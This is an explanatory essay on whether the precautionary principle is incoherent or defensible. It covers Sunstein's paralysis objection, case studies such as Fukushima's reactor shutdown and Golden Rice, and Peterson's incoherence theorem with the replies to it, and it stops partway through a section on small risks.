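# The precautionary principle and the risk of ruin: is it incoherent or defensible?

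## What does the precautionary principle say, and what counts as ruin?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm can justify protective action before the harm is proven. The popular summary is "better safe than sorry". Legislators and regulators have applied it mainly to the environment and public health, in disputes over toxic chemicals, fisheries, genetically modified crops and the climate. Much of its appeal comes from regulators having acted too late in the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos to the lungs while the causal link was scientifically unproven, and that the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

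The idea became a legal principle in the 1970s in Switzerland, Sweden and, most notably, Germany, as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*. It is now a general principle of European Union law, according to RECIPES's *Precaution for responsible innovation* (2022), a policy brief for European regulators. It has never had an agreed wording. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported variants in at least fourteen international documents and complained that its many definitions were incompatible.

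### Rio and Wingspread

Discussion of the precautionary principle keeps returning to two short texts. The first, Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), says that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ..." cost-effective action against environmental degradation. This rules out only one reason for delay. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) points out that people who continue a risky activity without precautions still conform to the wording, provided they do not cite scientific uncertainty as their justification.

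The Wingspread statement is more demanding. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) brought together 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference site in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), applies "when an activity raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". People should then take precautionary measures even if scientists have not fully established some of the causal links, and the activity's proponent, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement has no clause about cost. It also calls for an open and democratic process and an examination of every alternative, including doing nothing.

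Rio is the standard example of the weak version of the principle, under which lack of full certainty is not by itself a reason to postpone protective measures. Wingspread usually stands for the strong version, which prohibits an activity that may cause serious harm until its proponents show it is safe. Sunstein borrows a scheme from the legal scholar Richard Stewart that includes positions in between. A regulator might, for instance, keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, or require everyone who cannot show that the risk is negligible to use the best available technology.

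The main legal opponents in this debate use "strong" differently. Sunstein reads the strong principle as requiring regulators to act against any scientifically plausible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The law professor Noah Sachs defends a milder version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011). He rejects the Wingspread wording because it omits the word "serious". On his definition, some regulation is the default response to a serious threat, and the proponent of the activity has to make the case against it. That regulation could be a warning label or a ban. His recurring example is the American system for approving new medicines.

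How strict the strong version is also depends a good deal on what the proponent has to show. Sachs allows that a legislature could ask for proof that the benefits outweigh the risks. The strong version would then amount to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning with the burden of proof moved from the government to the firm.

### Harm, knowledge, remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found that the different wordings of the principle share a common structure, which Turner and Hartzell set out. Every formulation has a harm condition (what kind of damage is in prospect), a knowledge condition (how good the evidence for it has to be) and a remedy that follows if an activity meets both conditions. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this the "tripod" and shows how much its parts can vary. One version is roughly that an activity should be banned if it might lead to irreversible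 harm. Another is that a substitute should be found, where feasible, if there is some scientific evidence that the activity will lead to such harm. Other possible remedies are making the harm less likely, limiting the damage, or arranging in advance to repair it.

The knowledge condition is difficult to set. Nearly everything anyone does will meet it if bare possibility is enough. But Turner and Hartzell warn that if it is set high, the principle no longer applies where the science is uncertain, which is where its supporters wanted it to apply.

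People also use the principle in three ways: as a rule of choice, as a procedural requirement, and as an epistemic principle, meaning a rule about what to believe (Boyer-Kassem, *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, 2017).

A rule of choice picks an option, such as, in Steel's example, whether to cap arsenic in drinking water at 50, 10 or 5 parts per billion. A procedural requirement leaves the limit open but governs how officials choose it, including which arguments they may hear, who takes part and who has to prove what. On one reading, Rio is procedural, since it bars officials from treating a lack of certainty as a sufficient argument for delay. A reversed burden of proof is also procedural. It requires the proponent to meet some stated standard, which gives them a reason to collect data. That standard need not be absolute proof of safety, which no one could supply.

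As a rule about belief, the principle is that regulators should prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. Toxicologists do something similar when they divide the dose that animals tolerate, usually by 100, to get a dose they call acceptable for people. Philosophers disagree about whether toxicologists then believe the lower figure or only act as if it were true. It is useful to keep the three uses of the principle separate because an objection to one may not apply to the others. For example, a principle that can't be used to choose between 10 and 5 parts per billion might still be used to decide who pays for the toxicity tests.

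### A small choice

The remaining terms come from decision theory and can be explained with one example. A regulator must decide whether farmers along a river may replace an old pesticide with a new one. In an ordinary year, the new one gives much better harvests. In a flood year, either pesticide washes into the river, and the new one does slightly more damage there. The payoffs, on a scale where higher is better, come from a two-by-two table in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy; the river and the pesticides were added for this report.

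| | Ordinary year | Flood year |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old pesticide | 7 | 6 |
| Approve the new one | 15 | 5 |

Suppose long records put the chance of a flood year at 1 in 100. The regulator then faces *risk* in the decision theorist's sense, because she knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. If a new dam upstream makes the records useless, she still knows the four outcomes but has no probabilities for them. This is *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, whose *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921) distinguished risk from cases in which nobody can measure the probabilities.

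*Ignorance* is worse because the table is incomplete. The new pesticide may do something that no column covers. Boyer-Kassem relays two cases from the literature: the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, and the link between mad cow disease and a fatal human brain disease. Both outcomes were surprises, rather than known possibilities whose probability someone had put too low.

Real decisions seldom sit neatly in the first of these boxes. Hansson, in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), argues that known probabilities belong to textbook devices such as fair dice and coins, so that almost every actual decision is one under uncertainty, and those who treat it as risk have chosen to simplify. (In everyday English "risk" covers any unwelcome possibility, with or without a number, and the phrase "risk of ruin" uses it that way.)

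If the regulator has probabilities for the outcomes, she can calculate each option's *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Keeping the old pesticide has an expected value of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99. Approving the new one has an expected value of 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90, so she approves it. *Cost-benefit analysis* does the same calculation in money. Analysts estimate what people would pay for each benefit, or accept as compensation for each harm, weight the amounts by probability, and recommend the option with the highest net benefit. The method requires measuring every outcome, including dead fish and lost human lives, on one scale.

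*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the worst outcome is 6 with the old pesticide and 5 with the new one, so under maximin the farmers keep the old one. The rule needs only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst, so writers on precaution often use it when probabilities are missing. In this table, the farmers give up eight points in every ordinary year to save one point in a flood, which is very hard to defend if the chance of a flood really is 1 in 100.

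But if a flood would kill the river, so that the 5 becomes −1,000, the expected value of approval drops to 14.85 − 10 = 4.85. That is below the 6.99 for keeping the old pesticide, so the two rules agree, which shows that expected value can account for a disaster. If floods are then made ten times rarer, the expected value of approval rises to nearly 14 and the rules disagree again, because maximin gives the same answer whether the chance of a flood is one in a hundred or one in a billion.

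### Ruin

Ruin is a loss from which the whole system concerned cannot recover. A year at −1,000 is not ruin, because another year follows it. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues, takes the term from probability theory and insurance. Its standard example is a gambler who loses his entire fortune and so cannot return to the table. The biological example is a species that has died out. The technical name for such a state is an absorbing barrier, which a process can enter but never leave.

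A loss is ruinous when it rules out recovery, not simply when it is large. A gambler who loses nine tenths of his money can still place a bet and may win some of it back. Taleb and colleagues likewise argue that destroying all of humanity would be more than ten times as harmful as destroying a tenth of it, because it would also take away the future in which survivors would have rebuilt.

An irreversible loss can ruin one system without ruining the larger one it belongs to, so we have to specify which system we mean when we call a loss ruin. Boyer-Kassem suggests reading "irreversible" as having no way back within a span of time that matters to human life. By that test every death is irreversible, though humanity continues. Similarly, the extinction of a frog species is ruin for that species but, in most cases, not for life on Earth.

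Ruin is also distinct from systemic harm, which spreads through a connected system instead of staying where it began. A bankrupt gambler is ruined, but his ruin doesn't spread to others. The financial crash of 2008, which Taleb and colleagues use to illustrate how shocks cascade, spread across the world, but the world's economies recovered. Human extinction through a runaway pandemic would be both systemic and ruinous.

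Sunstein regards the weak version as sensible and close to a truism, but he objects to the strong one. He argues that every option open to a regulator, including doing nothing, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option and "leads in no direction at all". Steel describes the resulting dilemma, which critics often raise: weak readings are true but trivial, and strong ones are incoherent.

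Taleb and colleagues reply by narrowing the harm condition. Like the strong version, their principle requires whoever proposes an action to establish its safety to near-certainty, but only where the possible harm is systemic and amounts to ruin. Elsewhere they accept cost-benefit analysis and the usual techniques of risk management. Possible harm can still be a reason for caution in those cases, as it was with cigarettes before the evidence was available, but other considerations can outweigh it. Defenders of this ruin-restricted principle hold that it escapes the paralysis Sunstein describes because so few choices fall under it.

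## Does the principle forbid every option, including doing nothing?

Restricting the principle to ruin gives up most of its territory, and there is little reason to do that unless Sunstein's objection to the unrestricted version is sound. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, put the objection to general readers. He gave it at length in a law review the following year and returned to it in a book, *Laws of Fear*, in 2005. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

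1. The strong version forbids any step that carries a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, until someone shows that the step is safe.
2. Leaving an activity unregulated carries such a risk.
3. Regulating the activity also carries such a risk.
4. So does every measure in between.
5. Nobody can show that any of these steps is safe.
6. The strong version therefore forbids everything the regulator could do, including nothing.

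The conclusion follows from the premises. Supporters of the principle will readily grant premise 2, because the danger of leaving things alone is why they want a principle. They can hardly deny premise 5 either, since science seldom shows that a risk is close to zero. The premises left to dispute are 3 and 4, which are claims about the world, and 1, which is a claim about what the rule covers. Sunstein focuses almost entirely on premise 3, but the most interesting replies challenge premise 1.

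Sunstein argues that the strong version of the principle, applied to everything, rules out its own precautions. This goes further than the familiar complaint that a country that guarded against every remote danger would soon spend itself into poverty. Sunstein thinks that complaint is partly right, but he adds that poverty is bad for people's health, so a rule that really did forbid risks to health would forbid the spending too.

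### Arsenic in the water

One of Sunstein's examples is the American government's decision in 2001 about whether to lower the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous such small amounts were. Sunstein uses estimates that the lower limit would save between 5 and 112 lives a year and cost more than $200 million a year.

Keeping the old limit might therefore kill over a hundred people a year, so the strong version forbids it. But the new limit is dangerous too. Christine Todd Whitman, who then ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said that in parts of the West and Midwest the cost of removing arsenic had already forced water companies to close. Their customers dug private wells, where the water was worse.

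A rule that makes people poorer may also shorten some lives, because richer people tend to be healthier. Sunstein cites estimates of one statistical death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that regulation costs. A $200 million rule would therefore cause about 29 deaths a year on the first estimate and 4 on the last. With the worst figures for both costs and benefits, the lower limit would cause 29 deaths and prevent 5. With the best figures, it would cause 4 and prevent 112.

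Sunstein endorses none of these figures, and he says that researchers dispute both whether regulatory spending causes deaths and how it might do so. His argument doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because the strong version of the principle applies to any plausible risk, and this one is plausible because reasonable people believe in the link. A compromise limit of 20 parts per billion would presumably prevent only some of the arsenic deaths and still cause some deaths through regulatory spending.

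Regulation can do harm in two other ways. It can deprive people of a benefit, as when the long testing that protects patients from bad drugs also delays good ones, which critics of the American system call the "drug lag". It can also push people towards a substitute with its own dangers. Some of the materials that manufacturers would have used in place of asbestos were known to cause cancer, and a country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal.

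Sometimes the same substance may both harm people and protect them. Ground-level ozone damages people's health, but some evidence suggests it also protects them from skin cancer and cataracts by screening out sunlight. If an unproven causal link is enough to trigger the strong version of the principle, that version both requires and forbids strict regulation of ozone.

### Why it seems to give guidance

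If the strong version forbids everything, it is odd that so many people take it to forbid only particular things, such as nuclear reactors or genetically modified crops. Sunstein argues that this happens because people notice only some of the risks in a decision, and he names five habits of thought that determine which ones they notice.

The first is loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one likes a gain of the same size. It leads people to give more weight to a patient harmed by a new drug than to one whose cure never reaches the market, because they see the first as a loss and the second as only a missed gain. A belief that nature is benign has a similar effect, because it makes the new technology look dangerous and whatever preceded it look safe.

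People also judge a risk by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. The public worries a great deal about plane crashes and very little about heat waves. When an outcome is vivid, people may also stop asking how likely it is. In October 2002, when a sniper was shooting people around Washington, residents took precautions out of proportion to the danger. Sunstein thinks some of these precautions, especially those involving extra driving, probably put them at greater risk.

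He thinks the last habit, which he calls system neglect, is the most common. People consider one hazard and one remedy but not the remedy's other effects. Someone who wants to close a reactor for safety may never ask where the replacement electricity will come from.

This account fits what governments do. In the early 2000s Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease. Sunstein argues that every society has to select which risks to be cautious about, since none could be highly precautionary about everything at once.

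The psychology adds very little to the case against the principle, though. It explains why people might miss the paralysis if there is one, but not whether there is one, and people may have bad reasons for supporting a good rule. Other biases make people less cautious, including some that Sunstein lists himself. Officials neglect dangers that will only show up after they have left office. Most people are too optimistic about their own chances, and some treat a risk as negligible because worrying about it is unpleasant. A rule that favours caution could correct for all these biases, and Sunstein concedes that in some settings it does. But he answers that the people who lose from precaution, such as the poor farmers and consumers who might gain from genetically modified crops, may be just as easy to overlook.

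### How much harm does precaution do?

Premise 3 only needs plausible risks. Several researchers have tried to find out how large the actual harm is.

The best-known case is Japan, where a tsunami led to a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011. Within 14 months the country had stopped all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity became more expensive. In *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes properly.

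They used the large differences in price rises between regions. Each region had a single power company, whose prices the government regulated, and some companies had depended on reactors much more than others. In Chugoku, which had got 3 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, prices rose by 15 per cent between January 2011 and December 2014. In Hokkaido, which had got 44 per cent, they rose by a third. The economists collected monthly figures for 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014. They estimated how much less electricity households used when the price rose, then checked whether very cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive.

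It did, with an estimated 1,280 or more additional deaths in those cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28 per cent of Japan's population, so scaling the estimate to the whole country gives more than 4,500 deaths. By comparison, one projection of the eventual deaths from Fukushima's radiation is 130.

In a shorter research brief, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020) also counted 1,232 deaths from the evacuation around the plant, and concluded that the price rises had still probably killed more people than the accident. That conclusion depends on scaling up from the cities they studied, where the price rises caused 1,280 deaths, slightly fewer than the 1,362 from radiation and evacuation combined. But the evacuation was itself a precaution, so someone counting the deaths caused by precaution could reasonably add those 1,232 to the deaths from the price rises. Without any evacuation,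 though, radiation would presumably have killed more than 130 people.

I would put more weight on a different problem, which is that the accident had already happened.

Closing the reactors could not undo the earlier meltdown, but it lowered the chance of another. The period when the reactors were shut down cannot show how large that chance would have been if they had kept running. The study measures one downside of the shutdown well, but it doesn't compare that downside with the reduced risk of a meltdown.

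The evidence about hot weather is less consistent. The government had also asked people to save electricity, partly by using less air conditioning. Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017), in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, expected to find more deaths from heat. Instead they estimated that such deaths fell by 5 to 9 per cent in the 15 prefectures that had cut their electricity use the most. But He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared regions and periods with different saving targets and found that the campaigns raised mortality, particularly on extremely hot days. A study of the same conservation drive, reported by the news outlet Context, estimated 7,710 premature heat-related deaths a year.

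The studies' different designs may explain some of this disagreement. Kim and colleagues compared each prefecture before and after the earthquake, so their result could include the effects of anything else that changed in 2011, such as people taking more care in the heat. He and Tanaka used differences in targets between places, which better isolates the effect of the campaigns. But the disagreement is a reason to be careful with any single death toll from the shutdown.

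Golden Rice is an example of a delayed benefit. Its developers added two genes to ordinary rice so that the grain would contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. The developers had a prototype in 1999 and expected commercial varieties by 2002, but more than ten years later no country had introduced them. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) blamed the regulation of genetically engineered crops for the delay and estimated its cost to India.

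They estimated that about 1.4 million life years, meaning years of healthy life, were lost to death or illness over a decade. They used an earlier study's pessimistic scenario, in which the rice would save about 204,000 life years annually. Over ten years that comes to roughly 2 million, and discounting later years at 3 per cent reduces this to 1.4 million.

Wesseler and Zilberman also used the delay to estimate how large a cost the government feared. In their model, a government thinks that approval may have a large, irreversible cost and can wait to find out. They assumed an even chance that the fear would prove unfounded and an average wait of ten years. Under these assumptions, the government would delay only if it put the feared cost at $1.7 billion or more, about 85 times the cost of introducing the rice. This estimate reflects what officials believed only if they decided as the model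 assumes, and Wesseler and Zilberman acknowledge that officials may have been responding to political pressure instead.

The estimate of life years depends most on the starting date. If the rice was not ready for farmers in 2002, some of the lost decade was due to plant breeding, not regulation. Breeders later produced lines with more beta-carotene than the prototype. The calculation also relies on a forecast of how many people would have grown and eaten the rice, since there was no country where anyone could check. So the estimate supports the claim that keeping the rice off the market caused a large loss of life years only if the rice was ready and people would have eaten it.

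Defenders of precaution also have evidence. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't there. They judged only four to be false alarms. To count, a case had to involve actual regulation, and later evidence had to give scientists at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the suspected risk did not exist.

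About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, including acid rain. For another third, the science was still unsettled. Most of the rest were scares that no regulator had acted on, cases where the critics had considered only one of several dangers, or trade-offs between risks. The four confirmed false alarms were a crop blight, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and the swine flu of 1976.

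Swine flu is the case that best fits Sunstein's argument, because the precaution itself may have done harm. After an outbreak at an army base in New Jersey, in which one soldier died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the entire population. Many of the scientists he consulted thought that it was "better to be safe than sorry". About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases and six deaths. The epidemic never came, but Hansen and Tickner think the decision was defensible given what people knew at the time, since the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had killed about 70,000 and 33,000 Americans.

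Only four of the 88 cases were found to be false alarms, which weakens the long lists of unfounded scares that critics cite. But the 88 are cases critics had complained about rather than a sample of precautionary decisions, so the result doesn't show how often precaution goes wrong. The definition also favours the regulator, because no unsettled case counts as a false alarm.

More importantly for Sunstein's argument, a precaution can do more harm than good even when the risk it addresses is real. Arsenic is poisonous at some dose, and reactors do melt down. Sunstein objects to the harm that precautions against such risks can cause. Hansen and Tickner put trade-offs between risks in a separate category that by definition excludes false alarms, so their review and the Japanese study could both be entirely right.

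One of their trade-offs is a problem for him, though. In the 1970s American scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers use to preserve meat, can form carcinogens in the body. But nitrites also prevent botulism, which is often fatal, and nobody had a good replacement. In 1978, rather than ban nitrites, regulators made bacon producers use less of them and add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the reaction that forms the carcinogens. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no detectable amount of these carcinogens, and it was still protected against botulism.

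This is a measure "in between", and as far as anyone could tell, it reduced one risk without increasing the other. Premise 4 is still true under a literal reading of the strong version, because nobody had proved the new bacon safe. But a rule that doesn't distinguish this solution from a ban, or from doing nothing, leaves out a difference that regulators can plainly see.

### Can the strong version be repaired?

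Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein with a requirement he calls proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against that precaution. Efficiency requires preferring the less costly precautions among those that pass the consistency test.

The consistency test works well in the bacon case. Suppose the version of the principle in use is that regulators should restrict anything known to cause a fatal disease. A ban on nitrites fails the test because it would expose people to botulism. Lowering the nitrite dose while adding vitamin C passes and is cheap.

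The nuclear case is harder. Suppose a country should phase out any source of power that could plausibly cause serious harm to health. Reactors meet that description, but so do coal plants, so this version of the principle can't justify replacing one with the other. It might justify replacing reactors with wind and solar power, if there is enough of it. If there isn't, and people have to use less heating, the deaths that Neidell and colleagues estimated also count against the plan. When the thresholds for harm and evidence are this low, the principle may rule out every precaution, as Sunstein argued.

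Steel's solution is to let users of the principle require a more severe harm or stronger evidence until their version recommends an action without also forbidding it. For example, if only catastrophes count, the principle allows restricting greenhouse gas emissions as long as the restrictions could not plausibly cause a catastrophe themselves.

Sunstein anticipated amendments of this kind. He accepts that they can remove the paralysis, but says the amended principle is less distinctive and looks increasingly like weighing the health benefits of regulation against its health costs. I think this is only partly right, because the consistency test involves no weighing.

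Under the principle, side effects that fall short of a certain line don't count, however many there are. If the line is a catastrophe on the scale of a major reactor accident, the principle might not forbid a shutdown that causes 4,500 deaths over four years, whereas a cost-benefit analysis would count every death.

That keeps the principle distinct from cost-benefit analysis, but it makes the position of the line very important, and consistency alone doesn't determine it. Several versions may each be consistent yet recommend different things, and efficiency helps only after someone has chosen between them. So Steel's requirements show that a strict principle need not be paralysing, but not which strict principle to adopt.

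The other reply is that failing to prevent harm may not count as taking a "step". Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. If the strong version is about causing harm, it applies to a company that sells a dangerous drug but not to a regulator who keeps a useful one off the market, because the patients who die waiting are killed by their disease. The Wingspread wording partly supports this reading, since it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, and refusing permission isn't obviously an activity.

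On this reading premise 1 is false, at least in the form Sunstein needs, and the drug lag and Golden Rice no longer produce a contradiction, because the rule requires the regulator to wait. But the rule also restricts substitutes. When Japanese power companies restarted old coal, gas and oil plants, they were acting, and in a way that threatens people's health. A rule against causing harm would require them to prove those plants safe, which they couldn't have done. It would forbid both the reactors and the fossil fuels, but permit the government to let people go cold.

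Strictly speaking, that is guidance, because it leaves an option open, so the principle isn't paralysing. But it is terrible guidance, and it would be hard to explain to the families of the people who froze why their deaths mattered less because nobody had actively caused them. The distinction between acting and refraining is most plausible for private individuals, who can't be responsible for everything they fail to prevent, but a public health agency exists to prevent harm. Its officials also have to choose some policy, and a ban that stops a willing patient from buying from a willing seller looks much more like an act than an omission.

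A more modest form of the reply does better. A legislature could put the burden of proof on companies because they know most about their products and can best afford the tests, while leaving the agency free to consider what happens if it refuses approval. This practical justification needs no moral theory about omissions. But the rule is no longer the strong version of the principle, because the agency can approve a product whose safety nobody has fully shown.

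### Which versions the argument defeats

Sunstein's argument works against the strong version in its unrestricted form, where any plausible harm is enough to trigger the rule, cost is irrelevant, and the rule covers the effects of regulation as well as those of the activity. The argument depends on all three features. If the rule ignores the effects of regulation, it can still give guidance, though following that guidance may harm people.

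The objection doesn't apply to the weak version, and he never meant it to. He thinks the weak version is worth stating because industries do demand conclusive proof of harm, and some of the public agrees with them. He also looks favorably on the European Commission's guidelines of 2000, which ask officials to examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. He takes a similar view of "prudent avoidance", the idea that people should take cheap steps against uncertain dangers.

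Sachs's milder version of the strong principle mostly survives the objection as well, because it lets the company argue against regulation. If the company can argue that people will die without its product, then the harm done by regulation is part of the evidence, and no contradiction arises. Procedural versions mostly survive too, since a rule about who pays for toxicity tests can be expensive or slow, but it always requires someone to do something.

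The ruin-restricted principle changes premises 2 and 3, so Sunstein's argument would paralyse it only when every option, including not regulating, carries a risk of ruin. None of the cases in this section comes close. A few thousand deaths from cold are a disaster but not ruin, since Japan recovered from worse. Taleb and colleagues similarly point out that crossing the road endangers the pedestrian, not humanity. Sunstein later defended a special principle for catastrophes, so he doesn't think that every strict rule must fail.

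## Can the principle be a consistent rule of choice?

Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids everything. The philosopher Martin Peterson raised a different objection in his 2006 paper *The Precautionary Principle is Incoherent*. He treated the principle as a rule of choice, stated a version so weak that he thought no supporter could reasonably reject it, and proved that even this version conflicts with other conditions we want a rule of choice to meet.

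The proof doesn't need numerical probabilities. The regulator only has to rank outcomes by how good and how likely they are, and to divide them into fatal and non-fatal ones. "Fatal" simply marks a cut-off, which may be vague. The theorem has four conditions:

1. The minimal precautionary rule: if one option is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, the other is preferable. This applies only if the two fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.
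2. The Archimedean condition: a small enough change in the chance of a fatal outcome can be offset exactly by a change in the chances of ordinary ones.
3. Dominance: if one option turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, the other is not preferable to it.
4. Total Order: the regulator can rank any two options, and her rankings don't run in circles. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

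Peterson (2007), in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making*, illustrated Dominance and the Archimedean condition with everyday examples. Suppose you fall ill and have a pill that is already paid for, has no side effects and won't keep. By Dominance you should take it, because you will be no worse off whether or not it works. For the Archimedean condition, suppose a fever becomes more likely and a headache less likely. Your prospects are now slightly worse, but some reduction in your chance of dying would exactly make up for it. He grants that nobody may be able to make such a trade in practice, but he doesn't think this counts against the condition as an ideal.

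The conflict is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that either of the regulator's two pesticides could kill the river for good, and that the chances out of 100 are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Good harvests | Poor harvests | Dead river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old pesticide | 40 | 59 | 1 |
| Approve the new one | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The dead river is the fatal outcome. If a gap of 3 in 100 is enough to count as "sufficiently more likely", then under the minimal rule the regulator should keep the old pesticide. But suppose she values good harvests at 10, poor harvests at 0 and a dead river at −100. Both options then have an expected value of 3, because the better harvests exactly make up for the greater danger. The Archimedean condition allows this kind of trade. To follow the rule, she would have to think the two options equally good and also prefer the old pesticide, which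 is inconsistent.

A regulator could follow the minimal rule and refuse all such trades without contradiction. The theorem shows only that nobody can consistently accept all four conditions together, and it doesn't establish which one to drop.

Peterson drops precaution because he regards the other three conditions as fundamental to rational choice. He also thinks the precautionary principle would prohibit most clinical trials, which should continue because their benefits outweigh their risks. As an example of those risks, six healthy volunteers in London became critically ill in March 2006 in the first human trial of an antibody called TGN1412. Peterson's argument supports the Archimedean condition less than it appears to, because much of the benefit of a drug trial is lives saved later. Someone could accept a risk of death in order to save lives while denying that better harvests, or anything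 else short of preventing deaths, can make up for a greater chance of death.

### The exchange with Boyer-Kassem

Boyer-Kassem accepts that the proof is valid but rejects its premises. Peterson (2017) defended the premises in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, and Boyer-Kassem (2017) replied in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*.

One objection is that the theorem seems to require a complete list of what might happen, because every condition except Total Order compares outcomes. Many supporters of the principle think precaution matters most when there is no such list, as with the damage to the ozone layer. Peterson replied that he had assumed nothing about what the decision-maker knows, only that someone with more information could rank the outcomes. Boyer-Kassem largely accepted this reply.

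The objection would not have helped the principle much anyway. If the regulator has no idea what her options might lead to, she has very little information to apply a rule of choice to. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, points out that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule, cautious or otherwise, for people who know that their list of possible outcomes is incomplete.

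Boyer-Kassem also argues that the minimal rule misstates precaution, because it compares only the *most likely* fatal outcome of each option. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a team can attempt one of two repairs. With invented numbers for illustration, the first repair kills the team in a single situation, which has a 10 per cent chance of arising. The second kills them in eight different situations, each with a 5 per cent chance. The minimal rule compares 10 per cent with 5 per cent and favours the second repair, although its total chance of killing the team is 40 per cent.

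Peterson answered that it is better to merge the eight situations into one, and under that description the rule favours the safer repair. Boyer-Kassem objected that Peterson had not explained why this description is better. The eight situations might be quite different, such as explosions in eight separate devices.

Boyer-Kassem seems right about the wording, but a better-worded rule would face the same conflict. Stefánsson suggests using the minimal rule only where each option has a single possible fatal outcome. The conflict remains in the pesticide table, which is such a case. A rule that added up the probabilities of every way of killing the river would also favour the old pesticide.

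That leaves the Archimedean condition, which Peterson introduced for this theorem. He describes the intuition behind precaution as the thought that some outcomes are so bad that we should avoid them even if the possible benefit is enormous. Boyer-Kassem points out that anyone who believes this already rejects the condition, so the proof assumes what she denies. Peterson conceded that the intuition and the condition are at odds. Boyer-Kassem concluded that such a person is "just being inconsistent with something she does not adhere to—so what?" He thinks the theorem shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis, and that whether to follow precaution where they differ is a question about values, not rationality.

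This is a good defence of an uncompromising supporter, but many supporters are more moderate. Steel, for instance, says that defenders of the principle often dismiss absolutist readings as unfair distortions. If a supporter accepts that large enough ordinary benefits can sometimes justify a somewhat greater chance of catastrophe, she already accepts something very close to the Archimedean condition, so she can't complain that it begs the question.

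### Does it help if some goods can't be compared?

Boyer-Kassem also rejected the condition because there may be no common scale for harvests, species and human lives. If there isn't, it makes no sense to say that a gain in one exactly offsets a loss in another. Peterson suggested that the theorem could be extended to cover incomparable outcomes. Boyer-Kassem doubted that this could be done, but Stewart (2024) has now extended it in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*.

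Stewart asks only which options are acceptable in a given choice. He doesn't assume that the regulator has a preference between any two options, and two options can both be acceptable even if nobody can say how they compare. He also doesn't assume Dominance or Total Order. His version of the Archimedean condition requires only that, in at least one pair of options, the riskier one is acceptable even though it is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. The minimal rule makes the riskier option unacceptable in every such pair, so it directly contradicts this condition.

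A supporter therefore can't avoid the theorem by saying that lives and money are incomparable. But Stewart's proof also supports Boyer-Kassem's diagnosis. It removes everything inessential and leaves a direct conflict between a rule that never allows a certain trade and a condition that allows it at least once. This generality makes the theorem look less like a discovery about rationality.

Stewart strengthened another of Peterson's theorems, but this one is easier to avoid. It applies to a stricter rule, under which two options are equally good whenever they are equally likely to be fatal. Suppose two options are equally likely to cause one of two fatal disasters, but the first is more likely to cause the worse one. Under this rule the options are equally good, yet other things being equal, we should make the worse disaster less likely. A supporter can say that when two options are equally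 likely to be fatal, other differences between them still matter.

### Ignoring small risks

Stefánsson showed that a supporter who wants some trade-offs can't solve the problem by accepting only increases in risk that are too small to trigger the minimal rule. In the pesticide table, the regulator accepted an extra 3 chances in 100 of a dead river in exchange for better harvests, which was enough to trigger the rule. Under this compromise, she would accept only smaller increases.

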